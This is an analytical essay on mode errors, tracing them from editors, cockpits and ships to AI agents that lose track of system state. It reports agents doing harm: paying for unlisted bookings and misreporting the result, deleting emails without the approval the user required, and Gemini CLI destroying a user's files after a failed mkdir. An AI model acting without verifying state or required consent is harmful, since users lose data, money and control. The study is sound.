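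Sellen and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 15 experts, to test whether the pedal worked better simply because it left the fingers free. They added a pedal that switched modes with one press and back with the next. On the stricter count, this pedal produced about as many errors as the keyboard, and the pedal that users held down produced significantly fewer than either. The benefit therefore seems to come from having to maintain the mode actively, as with the Shift key that Raskin accepted. Still, the experiments involved only two modes and one very repetitive task. Sellen and colleagues acknowledge that a pedal would not suit someone using a portable computer on a plane, and that some systems need more than two modes.

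The experts had also developed a habit of pressing Escape again as a precaution when they were unsure of the mode. If they had already left insert mode, this at worst caused a beep. The toggle pedal offered no such precaution because each press switched the mode.

Some of the evidence is more favorable to modes. In the early 1980s, Poller and Garter compared experienced vi users with experienced users of emacs, an editor in which ordinary characters always go straight into the text. When making corrections marked on a printed page, the vi users left fewer errors in the finished file. The emacs users tended to take longer, possibly because they typed more slowly. The vi users made few mode errors and corrected them quickly, and the emacs users made some similar errors. When writing a review of a book or film, the emacs users did more of their editing during the first draft, which Poller and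 Garter saw as a possible advantage of modeless editing. They proposed adding a few movement and deletion commands to insert mode so that writers could make small changes without leaving it.

The comparison is limited because each group used the editor it already knew, and both the editors and the people who chose them may have differed in other ways. It still suggests that skilled users can work well with modes when mistakes appear on the screen at once and are easy to fix. Sellen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their experts made slightly more mode errors than the novices, perhaps because they could recover from errors so easily, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. In terms of the earlier calculation, practice seems to have reduced the loss L from each error more than the error rate p.

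### Strasbourg and the Royal Majesty

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 descending towards Strasbourg crashed on Mont Sainte-Odile. According to Aviation Today, the crew wanted to set the angle of descent, but the control unit was in vertical speed mode, so the number they entered set the rate of descent instead. Sarter and Woods describe an aircraft in which pilots enter both values through the same display and the two look almost the same. On such a display, an entry meant as 2.5 degrees can become 2,500 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 140 knots, that is about four times the intended rate of roughly 620 feet per minute.

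The accident report, as Rosenkrans quotes it, directly attributes the steep descent to a mode error, "an unintentional command on the part of the crew", who believed that a different vertical mode was active. However, Rosenkrans took the quotation from a website that collects evidence of problems with cockpit automation, and a sentence chosen as such evidence may omit reservations that the investigators expressed elsewhere. It is also harder to establish what the crew believed than which mode was active, because no instrument records beliefs.

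The passenger ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. About 52 minutes later, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose, according to a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1997). The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's heading and speed. The autopilot no longer corrected for wind and current, and over the next 33 hours the ship drifted off its route at an average of about half a knot. It ran aground on a shoal 10 miles east of Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

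The receiver did indicate the change. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), it was designed to chirp for one second and then show the letters "SOL" and "DR" on its small screen for as long as it remained in that mode. All the watch officers testified that they had not seen the letters on this voyage, although they had seen them before and knew what they meant. The receiver also had a switch that could trigger an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

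The autopilot did not detect the change either. The receiver marked its positions as invalid but still labelled them as coming from a GPS. The autopilot's manufacturer had expected a GPS receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or stop transmitting, so the autopilot accepted the estimated positions as real GPS positions. The autopilot also compared the GPS position with its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if they were more than 200 metres apart. But both positions were now estimates based on the ship's compass and speed log, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound.

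The officers had other evidence that something was wrong. The chief officer saw an object on the radar about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but could not confirm what it was because of glare from the sea. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles away. Because the GPS showed the ship on course, the second officer told the captain he had seen the next buoy when he had not. Lookouts reported high red lights, which were probably on radio towers on Nantucket and would not normally have been visible from the traffic lanes. The depth alarm could not warn the officers because it was still set to zero metres, the setting the crew used in port, instead of the usual three.

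The NTSB established that the receiver had changed mode and that the autopilot had not detected it. It attributed the grounding to the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge system, the company's failure to train them properly, deficiencies in the system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It did not name mode confusion as the probable cause. The grounding still fits the definition of a mode error, because the officers navigated as if the receiver were getting its position from satellites. But they lost track of the mode for several reasons, and checking the lights or the depth carefully could still have prevented the accident.

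### Whether the problem persisted

Mode errors still troubled airlines 15 years after Sarter and Woods's study. Rosenkrans quotes a 2004 paper in which Boeing researchers reported that a typical airliner had about 25 modes for thrust, direction and altitude. The display put a green box around each new mode, but pilots missed 30 to 40% of the changes.

He also describes incidents that pilots reported to NASA in 2007. In one, turbulence from another aircraft caused a Boeing 737 to leave the mode that was turning it to its assigned heading. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft was about 70 degrees off course before an air traffic controller corrected them. In another, the first officer of a DC-9 was cleaning the control panel with a wet wipe and accidentally switched the autopilot from holding altitude to climbing. Voluntary reports show that such errors still happened but not how often,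 because many crews may never notice or report one.

By 2006, regulators had accepted that design was part of the problem. That year, the first changes since 1964 to the US standard for flight guidance systems took effect. Under the revised standard, manufacturers should consider known causes of mode confusion, such as speed and heading knobs that feel alike. In an accompanying circular, regulators advise them to draw attention to newly active modes, for example by flashing the label for ten seconds.

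### Remedies and their costs

The most obvious remedy is better indications, which Norman recommended in 1983. Sarter and Woods suggest that displays should show what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. They also recommend using sound or touch, because pilots already have a lot to look at. They admit that researchers knew too little about how people shift attention between tasks to give designers much practical advice. The undetected green boxes suggest that adding another visual signal may not be enough.

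A history display would show the instructions the automation has received, how it has behaved, and what it is likely to do in its current mode. The prediction is difficult because the automation's future behaviour depends on events that haven't happened yet. Even a plain record of the past can be useful if someone reads it. An automatic logger on the Royal Majesty recorded the GPS course, and for almost the whole voyage it printed 197 or 0 degrees while the ship was heading 336. The shipping company later attributed these readings to the receiver being in dead-reckoning mode.

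A forcing function stops users from continuing until they have corrected a problem. In its simplest form, the system rejects an impossible command or does nothing. More elaborate versions ask what the user intends or try to correct the command automatically. Sarter and Woods note that this works only if there is just one acceptable way to carry out each intention, or if the system can infer the user's intention. Otherwise it has to question almost every action and will interrupt people at the wrong times. The system also needs information about the wider context.

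Under management by consent, a command takes effect only after every member of the team, including the automation, has agreed to it. This would stop one pilot from changing a mode without the other knowing and give both a shared record of their actions. But automation and teamwork are supposed to reduce each person's workload, and Sarter and Woods consider it counterproductive to make everyone check everything.

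The most direct remedy is fewer and simpler modes. Sarter and Woods note that this may conflict with the demands of different customers, and that the most precise or fuel-efficient way to fly varies with the circumstances. Sellen and colleagues describe a similar pressure in software, where the number of functions keeps growing but the number of basic actions available to the user does not. But Rosenkrans describes a Boeing design that would cover everything from taxiing to landing with only seven modes.

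Riley's team at Honeywell tried to eliminate modes from the pilot's controls. In their system, pilots build commands in the language of air traffic control, such as an instruction to cross a named point above a given altitude, so each command specifies both the action and the target. Ten pilots planned and modified a route with this system and with a modern graphical one. Those who finished both tasks needed about half as long with the Honeywell system, and one pilot could not complete the task with the graphical one. The results are promising, but Riley was reporting on his own design, and the test measured how quickly pilots worked and learned, not how many mode errors they made.

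## How agents lose track of state

Agents, like the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator, can be wrong about a system's state for different reasons. An agent may assume the system is in its default state without checking. Or it may have seen the current state, or even set it, and then lost track of it.

### Assuming a default state

In many online shops, checking out buys everything in the cart. If the cart still contains a banana from an earlier visit, an agent that adds the items its user wants and checks out will buy the banana too. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate what it calls "clean-slate" bias, the assumption that a system starts empty or in its default state. The paper describes this bias as the most pervasive and challenging failure in its tests. The contents of the cart, like those of the clipboard, are a mode in the broad sense.

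Li and colleagues' benchmark consists of seven simulated apps for activities such as messaging, shopping, booking flights and trading shares. Agents operate them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. More than 150 of the tools read or change the apps' stored data, and about as many others, such as unit converters, store nothing. A random seed determines each app's initial contents, so an agent can find out what they are only by looking. They wrote 47 tasks by hand, the longest of which takes more than 60 tool calls. A program compares the final state of the apps with the correct one, and a run succeeds only if the agent has made every necessary change and no others.

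In one run, a user named Bobby Shaw ended a long list of requests to Gemini 3 Flash by asking for the cheapest economy seat from Zurich to Warsaw. His account already held an unpaid booking for a later flight in the name of Carl Lee, the only passenger saved in the app. The agent booked the new seat for Carl Lee too, then called a tool that pays for all bookings, without listing them first. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the wrong passenger name and do not discuss the older booking. The agent presumably paid for that as well, which would leave Carl Lee with two tickets and the user with none. The tool returned only a message that all bookings had been checked out, and the agent told the user about a single seat for $930. The reference solution lists the bookings, removes the old one and adds Bobby Shaw as a passenger before paying.

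In a run where the user wanted to fly from Chicago to Singapore, Claude Opus 4 also paid for all bookings without listing them first. It passed, evidently because there was no old booking to pay for. The success rates therefore understate how often agents skip the check, because an agent that skips it can still pass if its default assumption happens to be true. Agents do sometimes check. For example, Gemini 3 Flash asked for a summary of the cart before paying for an order of grapes.

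Gemini 3 Flash had the highest success rate of the models tested, 55.3%. Three volunteers who knew language-model agents well reached 93.6% when typing commands to the same tools. They made about as many successful calls per task as Gemini 3 Flash (10.1 against 10.2), so their lead did not come from checking everything. Wrong assumptions about the starting state explain only part of the gap. GPT-5.1, for example, often gave up after a temporary network error and succeeded in 19.1% of its runs. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

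### Settings that a tool depends on

An agent's wrong assumption about state does less damage if the tool refuses to run. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) simulates a phone on which sending a message requires cellular service, and turning on cellular service requires low-battery mode to be off. The user mentions neither setting. An agent that tries to send a message without cellular service gets a connection error, from which it can work out what to change.

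The models in that test are now obsolete, but the larger ones did surprisingly badly on tasks with such dependencies. GPT-4 scored 69.2 and Claude 3 Opus 74.5, while the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 82.6 and 84.5. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' tendency to issue several calls at once, even when one call depends on another. For example, a model might turn on cellular service and send the message in the same step, although the message can't be sent until the phone is connected. The model then has the current mode right but is wrong about when it will change. GPT-4o, the best model overall, was an exception and scored 84.0.

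The share-trading app in ComplexMCP also reports errors clearly. It requires the user to enter a password before each order. Gemini 3 Flash tried to sell three holdings without asking for the password, and each time the tool returned an error giving the reason. Before the fourth order, the agent asked for the password. The mistakes added a few calls. Checking out a cart with a banana in it produces no error, so the agent has no similar chance to learn.

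Sometimes the agent cannot inspect the state directly. *τ²-Bench* (2025) simulates conversations in which an agent gives technical support to a phone company's customer. The agent can look up the customer's account, but the relevant settings are on the phone. Only the customer, played by another program, can operate the phone, using 15 tools that read its state and 15 that change it. If the customer has no mobile data, for example, the agent may need to ask whether airplane mode is on.

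One of the customer's tools is called `toggle_airplane_mode`. If it works as its name suggests, an agent that tells the customer to use it without asking whether airplane mode is on may have them turn it on instead of off. The benchmark checks whether the phone works at the end, so an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that asks.

### Losing track of the working directory

An agent that has changed folders itself has usually seen enough to know where it is, but it can still lose track. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) examined 142 failed runs by three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, on five benchmarks covering airline bookings, retail orders, customer relations, medical records and a simulated Linux file system. The file-system tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calling. For each run, they identified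 the first step that went wrong, ignoring mistakes that the agent corrected without affecting the outcome.

In the file-system tasks, agents were often wrong about the working directory and ran file operations in the wrong place. Song and colleagues class this as a state awareness failure, in which the agent is wrong about its position in the environment. Such failures made up 23% of GPT-4.1's file-system failures and 29% of GPT-4.1 mini's. For o3, the paper reports 10% "of all failures". This must also refer to o3's file-system failures, because 89% of those were failures to follow the user's instructions, leaving only 11% for all other kinds.

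These percentages are based on very few runs. GPT-4.1 failed 13 of the 30 file-system tasks that Song and colleagues analysed, and three of those failures were of this kind. The figure for o3 may be based on a single run. The paper is also inconsistent about other categories. Its text attributes 40% of GPT-4.1's file-system failures to not following instructions, but its table shows seven of 13, or 54%.

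GPT-4.1 made no state awareness errors on the other four benchmarks. Many of the tools in those benchmarks look up or change a particular customer, reservation or patient record, whereas the file-system tools include the setter tool `cd`. These results fit the idea that naming the target protects agents from mode errors, but the benchmarks differ in many other ways.

Song and colleagues then modified the tools to report any change of state. For instance, `cd` now returned the new working directory and a list of its contents. GPT-4.1's state awareness failures fell from three to one in the 30 tasks.

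That is very weak evidence that the change worked. If it had made no difference and the four failures had fallen at random among the 60 runs, the second set of 30 would have contained at most one of them about 31% of the time. Song and colleagues had also designed their improvements around failures in the same 30 tasks. On another 20 tasks held back from each benchmark, the improvements raised success rates by an average of 7.0%, but that figure combines several changes, such as tools that sort results or check an airline's rules for the agent. Announcing state changes takes little effort and has a clear logic, and these are stronger reasons to do it than this experiment.

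### Terminal agents in 2026

No comparable breakdown of the Leaderboard's file-system failures seems to exist for models released in 2026. The closest recent figures cover one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running in a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this agent made an error about the state of its environment or task that blocked or slowed its work on four sets of command-line tasks. The rate was 7.7% on LongCLI-Bench, which has only 21 tasks, 14.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 19.5% on SetupBench and 23.3% on BashArena.

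These percentages give the share of errors among the episodes that DeepSeek-V4-Flash could judge with confidence, averaged over tasks. A program had first selected episodes in which a state error might have occurred, so the percentages are not error rates per command or per task. The errors include forgotten facts, pointless repetition and inconsistent goals as well as outdated information and wrong paths, so mode errors probably make up only part of the total.

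The figures also leave out some mode errors. The judge counted a failed path as an error only if earlier output had given the agent enough information to avoid it, which excluded cases where a tool had never revealed the state. The judge also normally saw only the eight steps before the suspected error, so it could not have recognised that an agent had forgotten a `cd` from 40 steps earlier. The figures are best read as evidence that a 2026 model still overlooks information in its recent context. The agent sometimes wrote commands for the wrong situation, but it could write commands correctly. The share that failed because of faulty syntax, a wrong path or a similar mistake rounded to 0.0% on all four benchmarks.

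*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent that overlooks an error message. A shell command fails because the agent lacks permission, but the agent keeps issuing commands that depend on the change it thinks it has made. The tool reported this failure, whereas in a silent failure the agent receives no warning.

An agent can also recognise which mode it is in and still fail to leave it. *Terminal-World* (2026) reports a run in which the agent correctly recognised that its terminal was stuck in a heredoc, a mode in which the shell treats each new line as text until it reaches a closing marker. The agent's first attempt to exit failed, and it did not find another way out.

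### How the record of a state change disappears

Models can become less accurate as their context grows, even when all the relevant information is still there. *Slipstream* (2026) cites reported losses of 13.9% to 85%. In a long session, the line that names the current folder may still be in the context without affecting the next command, much like the pilots' inert knowledge. Song and colleagues observed a similar problem in their agents, which sometimes got simple operations wrong in the middle of a task, such as averaging a list of times. The model consistently got these operations right when it was given only the relevant numbers.

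Harnesses also remove information to make room in the context. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested one method that keeps the name and arguments of each old tool call but replaces its result with a placeholder. This could make an agent lose track of its current folder. An old `cd Builds/Xcode` would stay in the context, but without its result the agent could not tell whether it had succeeded. An old `pwd` would be useless, because the folder's name was in the result.

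A more drastic method is compaction, in which a model summarises the run so far and the agent continues from the summary. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) lists Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex among the products that do this. In its tests of four models, summary length hardly depended on the length of the text. If that holds generally, compaction removes a larger share of the details from longer sessions. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the harness sends the model only the compacted version from then on. The model can recover a missing detail only through a tool call.

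Compaction replaces an agent's earlier context with a summary, which may leave out state that still affects its commands. If the summary lists the files the agent has edited and its next task but not its current folder, the agent can no longer tell from its context which files `rm -rf *` would delete, even though the shell is still in the same folder.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) reports that compaction can distort the state of a task as well as leave parts of it out. According to *Beyond Compaction* (2026), these distortions cannot be detected from the summary alone. A summary that names the wrong folder is probably more dangerous than one that names none, because a careful agent might notice the omission and run `pwd`.

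### How much compaction costs

Salle and colleagues found that compaction often did little harm to an agent's performance on its main task. They varied the context length at which one harness, OpenCode, began compaction while agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs and trained small language models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed about equally well whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens (units of text, often parts of words) or much later. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, was more sensitive to this length. It scored about 0.60 on reproducing papers when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or more, but only 0.38 at 160,000.

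Salle and colleagues' explanation is that agents keep most of their progress in files, which they can reread. Instructions are more easily lost when the context is summarized. In the program-rebuilding task, three rules forbade copying the original program, using the internet, and submitting unoriginal work. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the harness's instructions explicitly called for constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the previous one, so an omitted rule does not reappear by itself.

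On average, Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions, in which summaries omitted 6.2% of users' requirements for what to build but 36.8% of their instructions about what not to do or touch.

Like a rule, the working directory may not appear in any project file, but an agent can recover it with a single `pwd`. It can recover many other modes too, if a tool exists to read them and the agent thinks to use it. Making information available is not enough, however. When Salle and colleagues saved the whole conversation to a file and told the agent where to find it, no model did clearly better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper task fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

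There is also some reason to expect summaries to preserve modes better than they preserve rules. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) finds that summaries prioritize the agent's goals, working state and next steps. In its example of a failure, a summary omitted a rule, the user's requirement for approval, and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent then deleted ten emails without asking. This was not clearly a mode error, because the agent may have been right about the state of the mailbox.

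*Meta-Task* (2026) gives a much higher estimate of the damage, attributing 47.3% of the 146 failed terminal-agent runs it analyzed to information lost in compaction. This figure is hard to reconcile with Salle and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the two studies measured different things and used different models and tasks. Salle and colleagues varied when compaction occurred and compared the scores, while *Meta-Task* assigned causes to runs that had already failed, which is more open to interpretation. *Meta-Task* describes the lost information as task constraints, and none of these studies shows how often compaction makes an agent forget its folder, database or account.

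### Subagents

A harness can also keep contexts short by giving part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window. Salle and colleagues leave comparing subagents with compaction to future work, and nobody seems to have measured how often subagents are wrong about the state they start in.

A subagent with a fresh context knows about earlier events only from what the main agent or the harness passes to it. Suppose the main agent is working in `Builds/Xcode` and asks a subagent to delete the folder `old`. If the subagent uses the same shell, the command will delete the right folder, though the subagent may not know which directory it is in. If the harness starts a new shell at the top of the project, the same command will delete the wrong folder if there is also one named `old` there. An instruction that gives the full path works in both cases.

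### Whether stronger models make fewer of these errors

ComplexMCP offers the best comparison of side effects because Li and colleagues counted unwanted changes separately from failures to complete a task. For each task, they divided the number of unwanted changes by the number of required changes. A model that does very little will make few unwanted changes, so the last column of the table divides the rate of unwanted changes by the rate of correct ones. This ratio is only a rough guide because both rates are averages over the 47 tasks.

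| Model or group | Successful runs | Required changes made | Unwanted changes per 100 required | Unwanted changes per 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.9% | 26.7% | 2.6 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.1% | 24.6% | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.3% | 54.4% | 7.7 | 14.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.3% | 75.8% | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.7% | 76.5% | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8% | 42.9% | 4.2 | 9.9 |
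| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.7% | 81.2% | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 85.8% | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Human volunteers | 93.6% | 97.7% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro made more unwanted changes than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also did almost twice as much of the work. Relative to the work done, newer models made fewer unwanted changes than older ones from the same company, though the improvement was small for Gemini Pro and the rate for Gemini 3 Pro varied considerably between runs. Per correct change, even Gemini 3 Flash made about six times as many unwanted changes as the volunteers. Not all of these unwanted changes resulted from wrong assumptions about the starting state, and Li and colleagues do not give separate figures for those that did.

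o3 also seems to have lost track of the working directory less often than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which suggests improvement, but a handful of runs cannot establish a trend. A model does not necessarily have to be large to do well, either. Song and colleagues also tested xLAM-2 8B, a small model trained specially for tool use, and it did so well on the file-system tasks that their changes to the tools brought no further gain. Most of its remaining failures came from not following the user's instructions.

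The harness may matter as much as the model. Bin and colleagues tested two versions of DeepSeek-V4, Flash and the more expensive Pro, in three harnesses on software repairs. Switching harnesses changed the success rate by up to 21 percentage points, compared with at most 2.5 for switching models. These rates measure success on the whole task, so they don't show whether a better harness reduced mode errors in particular.

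Most of these studies count failed tasks, which is a poor measure of harm. An agent that looks for a file in the wrong folder may fail without damaging anything, and one that deletes files there may still finish the job its user wanted. Bin and colleagues flagged commands that might be irreversible, use excessive permissions, expose secrets or affect outside systems. These made up between 0.5% and 4.5% of commands, depending on the benchmark, but there are no figures for how many followed an error about the state.

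## State changes and failures that the agent is not told about

An agent can remember everything it has seen and still be wrong about the system it is working on. A failed call may appear to have worked, a successful call may appear to have failed, or someone else may change the system after the agent has checked it. In each case the agent had good reason for its belief when it formed it, so a better memory or a longer context window would not prevent the error.

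### Failures that look like successes

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when a tool breaks without producing an error message. Its 327 tasks use a simulated retailer's data. The benchmark has 1,665 tools, too many to show the model at once, so the agent has to search for the ones it needs. Each tool takes some information and returns other information. For example, one takes an order number and returns the status of the refund. Every task needs at least five calls, and many calls use values that earlier ones returned. With every tool working, the best of the ten models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 77.1% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 51.9%.

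Liu and colleagues then replaced some of the tools that led to the answer, always leaving at least one route open. Some replacements returned an explicit error, such as a message that the endpoint was unavailable. Others failed silently, returning a wrong value with no sign of an error. A third group performed a related but different task, such as looking up the status of the order instead of the refund. When the researchers kept the replaced tools the same and varied only the type of fault, silent failures produced the lowest accuracy in all four models they compared.

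One analysis examined what agents did after calling a faulty tool, using Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. After a silent failure, the agents passed the bad value on to a later call in 42.2% of cases, with rates of 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama. After an explicit error, the rate was zero.

The zero is unsurprising, because an agent is unlikely to mistake an error message for an order number. Even after explicit errors, some agents continued on the broken route, searching for tools that would use the information the failed tool should have supplied. On the other hand, the 42.2% may be too low for real systems. Liu and colleagues' example of a silent failure is a refund status of "tuna", which an agent could reject by common sense, but common sense would not reveal that a refund was wrongly marked as pending.

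Agents rarely called the tools that did a different job, presumably because the name and description made the difference clear. These made up at most 3% of the faulty tools that any of the four models called. When agents in failed runs made calls that brought them no closer to the answer, they had usually (in 71.1% of cases) already found a tool that would have helped.

Whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues told it to continue exploring, up to five times per task, but most models gained less than five percentage points. This makes sense if the agents failed because they had accepted a bad value earlier, since a request to continue does not identify that value.

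Reusing a bad value is a mistake in the argument, not strictly a mode error, because the agent can still be right about what the command will do. A call that looks up order 4417 does the same thing whether or not 4417 is the right order. The remedy is still the one Norman recommended for modes, making the system's state visible, which here means that the tool has to report that it failed.

### The folder that did not exist

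An agent that mistakes a failure for a success can also go on to make a mode error in the strict sense. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, product manager Anuraag Gupta lost files on 21 July 2025 while trying Gemini CLI, Google's command-line programming agent. He had asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move its files into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project".

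WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) retells Gupta's account. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename the folder it was in, and suggested creating a new folder and moving the files there. It ran `mkdir` to create the folder. By Gupta's account this command failed, but the agent ran commands to move the files as if the folder existed. When Gupta could not find the new folder, he asked the agent to undo the moves. It tried to retrieve the files from the folder that had never existed, then told him it had lost his data.

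According to Gupta, the Windows `move` command puts a file into the destination if that is an existing folder, but renames the file to the destination's name if nothing of that name exists. He concluded that the agent had renamed every file to "anuraag_xyz project", each overwriting the one before, until only the last was left.

This part of his account is doubtful. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command and had used AI to help write the analysis. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, one commenter objected that `move` stops with an error when asked to move several files to a single file name. Another pointed out that the overwriting should have left one file with the new name, and that the output Gupta published showed no such file. Nobody in the discussion established where the files went.

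The commenters did agree that `move` either moves or renames a single file, depending on whether the destination folder exists. The folder's existence is therefore a mode. The agent issued a command that would have been right if the folder had existed, which is a mode error regardless of what then happened to the files. One commenter complained that the command's meaning depends on the folder structure "as a hidden variable", and said that moving and renaming should be separate commands.

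A backslash at the end of the destination would have removed the ambiguity, because `move` would then have treated the destination only as a folder. A commenter who tried this with a missing folder got an error, and no files moved.

It is also unclear why the agent did not notice that `mkdir` had failed. Google's tutorial *Gemini CLI Deep-Dive* says that the agent's shell tool captures a command's output, error messages and exit code, a number that shows whether the command succeeded. If the tool did so here, the model had the evidence and overlooked it. But the harness may have lost the error. One commenter had seen programming agents that did not receive the result of a failed command, or received only part of the output. Another wondered whether Gemini CLI had blocked `mkdir` because the new folder would have been outside the project.

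ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers* reports that the agent told Gupta the command had "likely failed silently". This explanation is a guess, because a model that explains its mistake afterwards is inferring the cause from the same record that misled it.

Gupta's main criticism holds under any of these explanations. The agent never listed the parent folder to confirm that the new folder existed. That check would have taken a few seconds, and the next commands put all of his files at risk.

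### Successes that look like failures

Suppose an agent asks a server to send a customer a welcome message. The server sends it, but its reply to the agent gets lost, and after 30 seconds the agent receives a timeout error. The agent can't tell from the error, or from anything else in its record, whether the message was sent. If it tries again, the customer gets two messages.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, call a tool atomic if its response faithfully reflects what the call did. They describe four ways in which real tools fall short:

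- The call times out after the server has started or finished the work.
- The call works, but the change takes a while to appear, so a check made straight afterwards shows the old state.
- Only part of the work gets done, and the tool may still report success.
- The call fails because another agent or process has changed the data since the agent last looked.

Their remedy is a wrapper, a layer of software between the agent and the tool. When a response is ambiguous, the wrapper waits briefly and then checks whether the intended result is already there. If it is, the wrapper reports success. If not, the wrapper sends the call again with an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeat. If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper checks again. Someone has to write a thorough check for each kind of action. For an invoice, the check has to confirm that the row in the table has the right amount,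 not just that the row exists.

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulated system with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite. The baseline agent had instructions to retry failed calls without checking. One task was to create a customer record, mark the customer as active and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to update a row for an invoice, create a matching record and mark it as recorded. The simulator introduced all four faults at random. The probability of a timeout was 5% at the low fault level, 20% at the medium level and 35% at the high level. Each agent did each task 25 times at each level, for a total of 300 runs.

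| Task | Faults | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Runs with duplicates, baseline | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

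The wrapper reduced duplicates in every setting. Mansoor and colleagues call all six reductions significant, but their p-values for the customer task at low and medium faults (0.050 and 0.062) narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. Each setting had only 25 runs, so an observed rate of 0% could still mean a true rate of up to about 13%.

The baseline's duplicate rates mainly reflect how many faults the simulator introduced. If each of a task's three steps has a 35% chance of timing out, at least one will time out in 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%, of runs, which is close to the 72% and 76% in the table. An agent that always retries will turn nearly all of those timeouts into duplicates. The experiment shows that checking first works better than an instruction not to check, but not how often agents retry blindly without being told to, or how often real tools time out after doing the work.

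The success rates are harder to interpret. At the high fault level, the agent with the wrapper succeeded in every run of the customer task but produced duplicates in 20% of them. The task called for exactly one message, so either the duplicates were not messages or the success measure did not count them as failures. The duplicate rate is a better measure of how well the wrapper serves its purpose.

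The wrapper also left a fair number of duplicates. One likely reason is that a check can itself return an outdated state, which makes the wrapper repeat an action that has already happened. In addition, with the experiment's limit of one retry, the published procedure ends after the second attempt and reports failure without reading the response. If the actual code does the same, the wrapper will sometimes report a successful action as failed, which is the kind of error it is supposed to prevent.

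In a separate run of the customer task at the medium level, Mansoor and colleagues compared the wrapper with a version that checked but never retried. That version succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in about 20%, compared with about 72% and 28% for the full wrapper and 58% and 42% for the baseline. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the check.

When an agent can't check if an action worked, the decision to retry depends on which mistake is worse. Let r be the probability that the first attempt worked, D the loss from doing the action twice, and M the loss from not doing it. Retrying has an expected loss of rD, ignoring the chance that the retry also fails, and giving up has an expected loss of (1 − r)M. Retrying is better only when r is less than M/(M + D). If paying a bill twice is ten times as bad as not paying it, the agent should retry only when the chance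 that the first payment went through is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Fetching a web page twice does no harm, so the agent may as well retry.

If an agent resends a message because it wrongly believes the first call failed, it has made an error of belief but not strictly a mode error. The command sends one message whether or not the first call worked, and the only difference is whether the message is still wanted. Retrying a toggle after the first call worked is a mode error, because the second call reverses the first. Checking the state before repeating a call prevents both errors.

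### Changes between the check and the action

Even a wrapper that correctly checks for an earlier message before resending can send a duplicate. Suppose the first request is still waiting in a queue when the wrapper checks. The wrapper finds no message, but the server processes the first request before the wrapper sends the second. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when the server does not recognise repeated requests.

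Programmers call this a race because the result depends on which of two events happens first. In the following example, two agents share one shell, and the first means to empty the build folder.

| Time | Event | Working directory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Agent A runs `pwd` and reads that it is in Builds/Xcode | Builds/Xcode |
| 10:00:04 | Agent B runs `cd ../..` | Top of the project |
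| 10:00:09 | Agent A runs `rm -rf *` | Top of the project, now empty |

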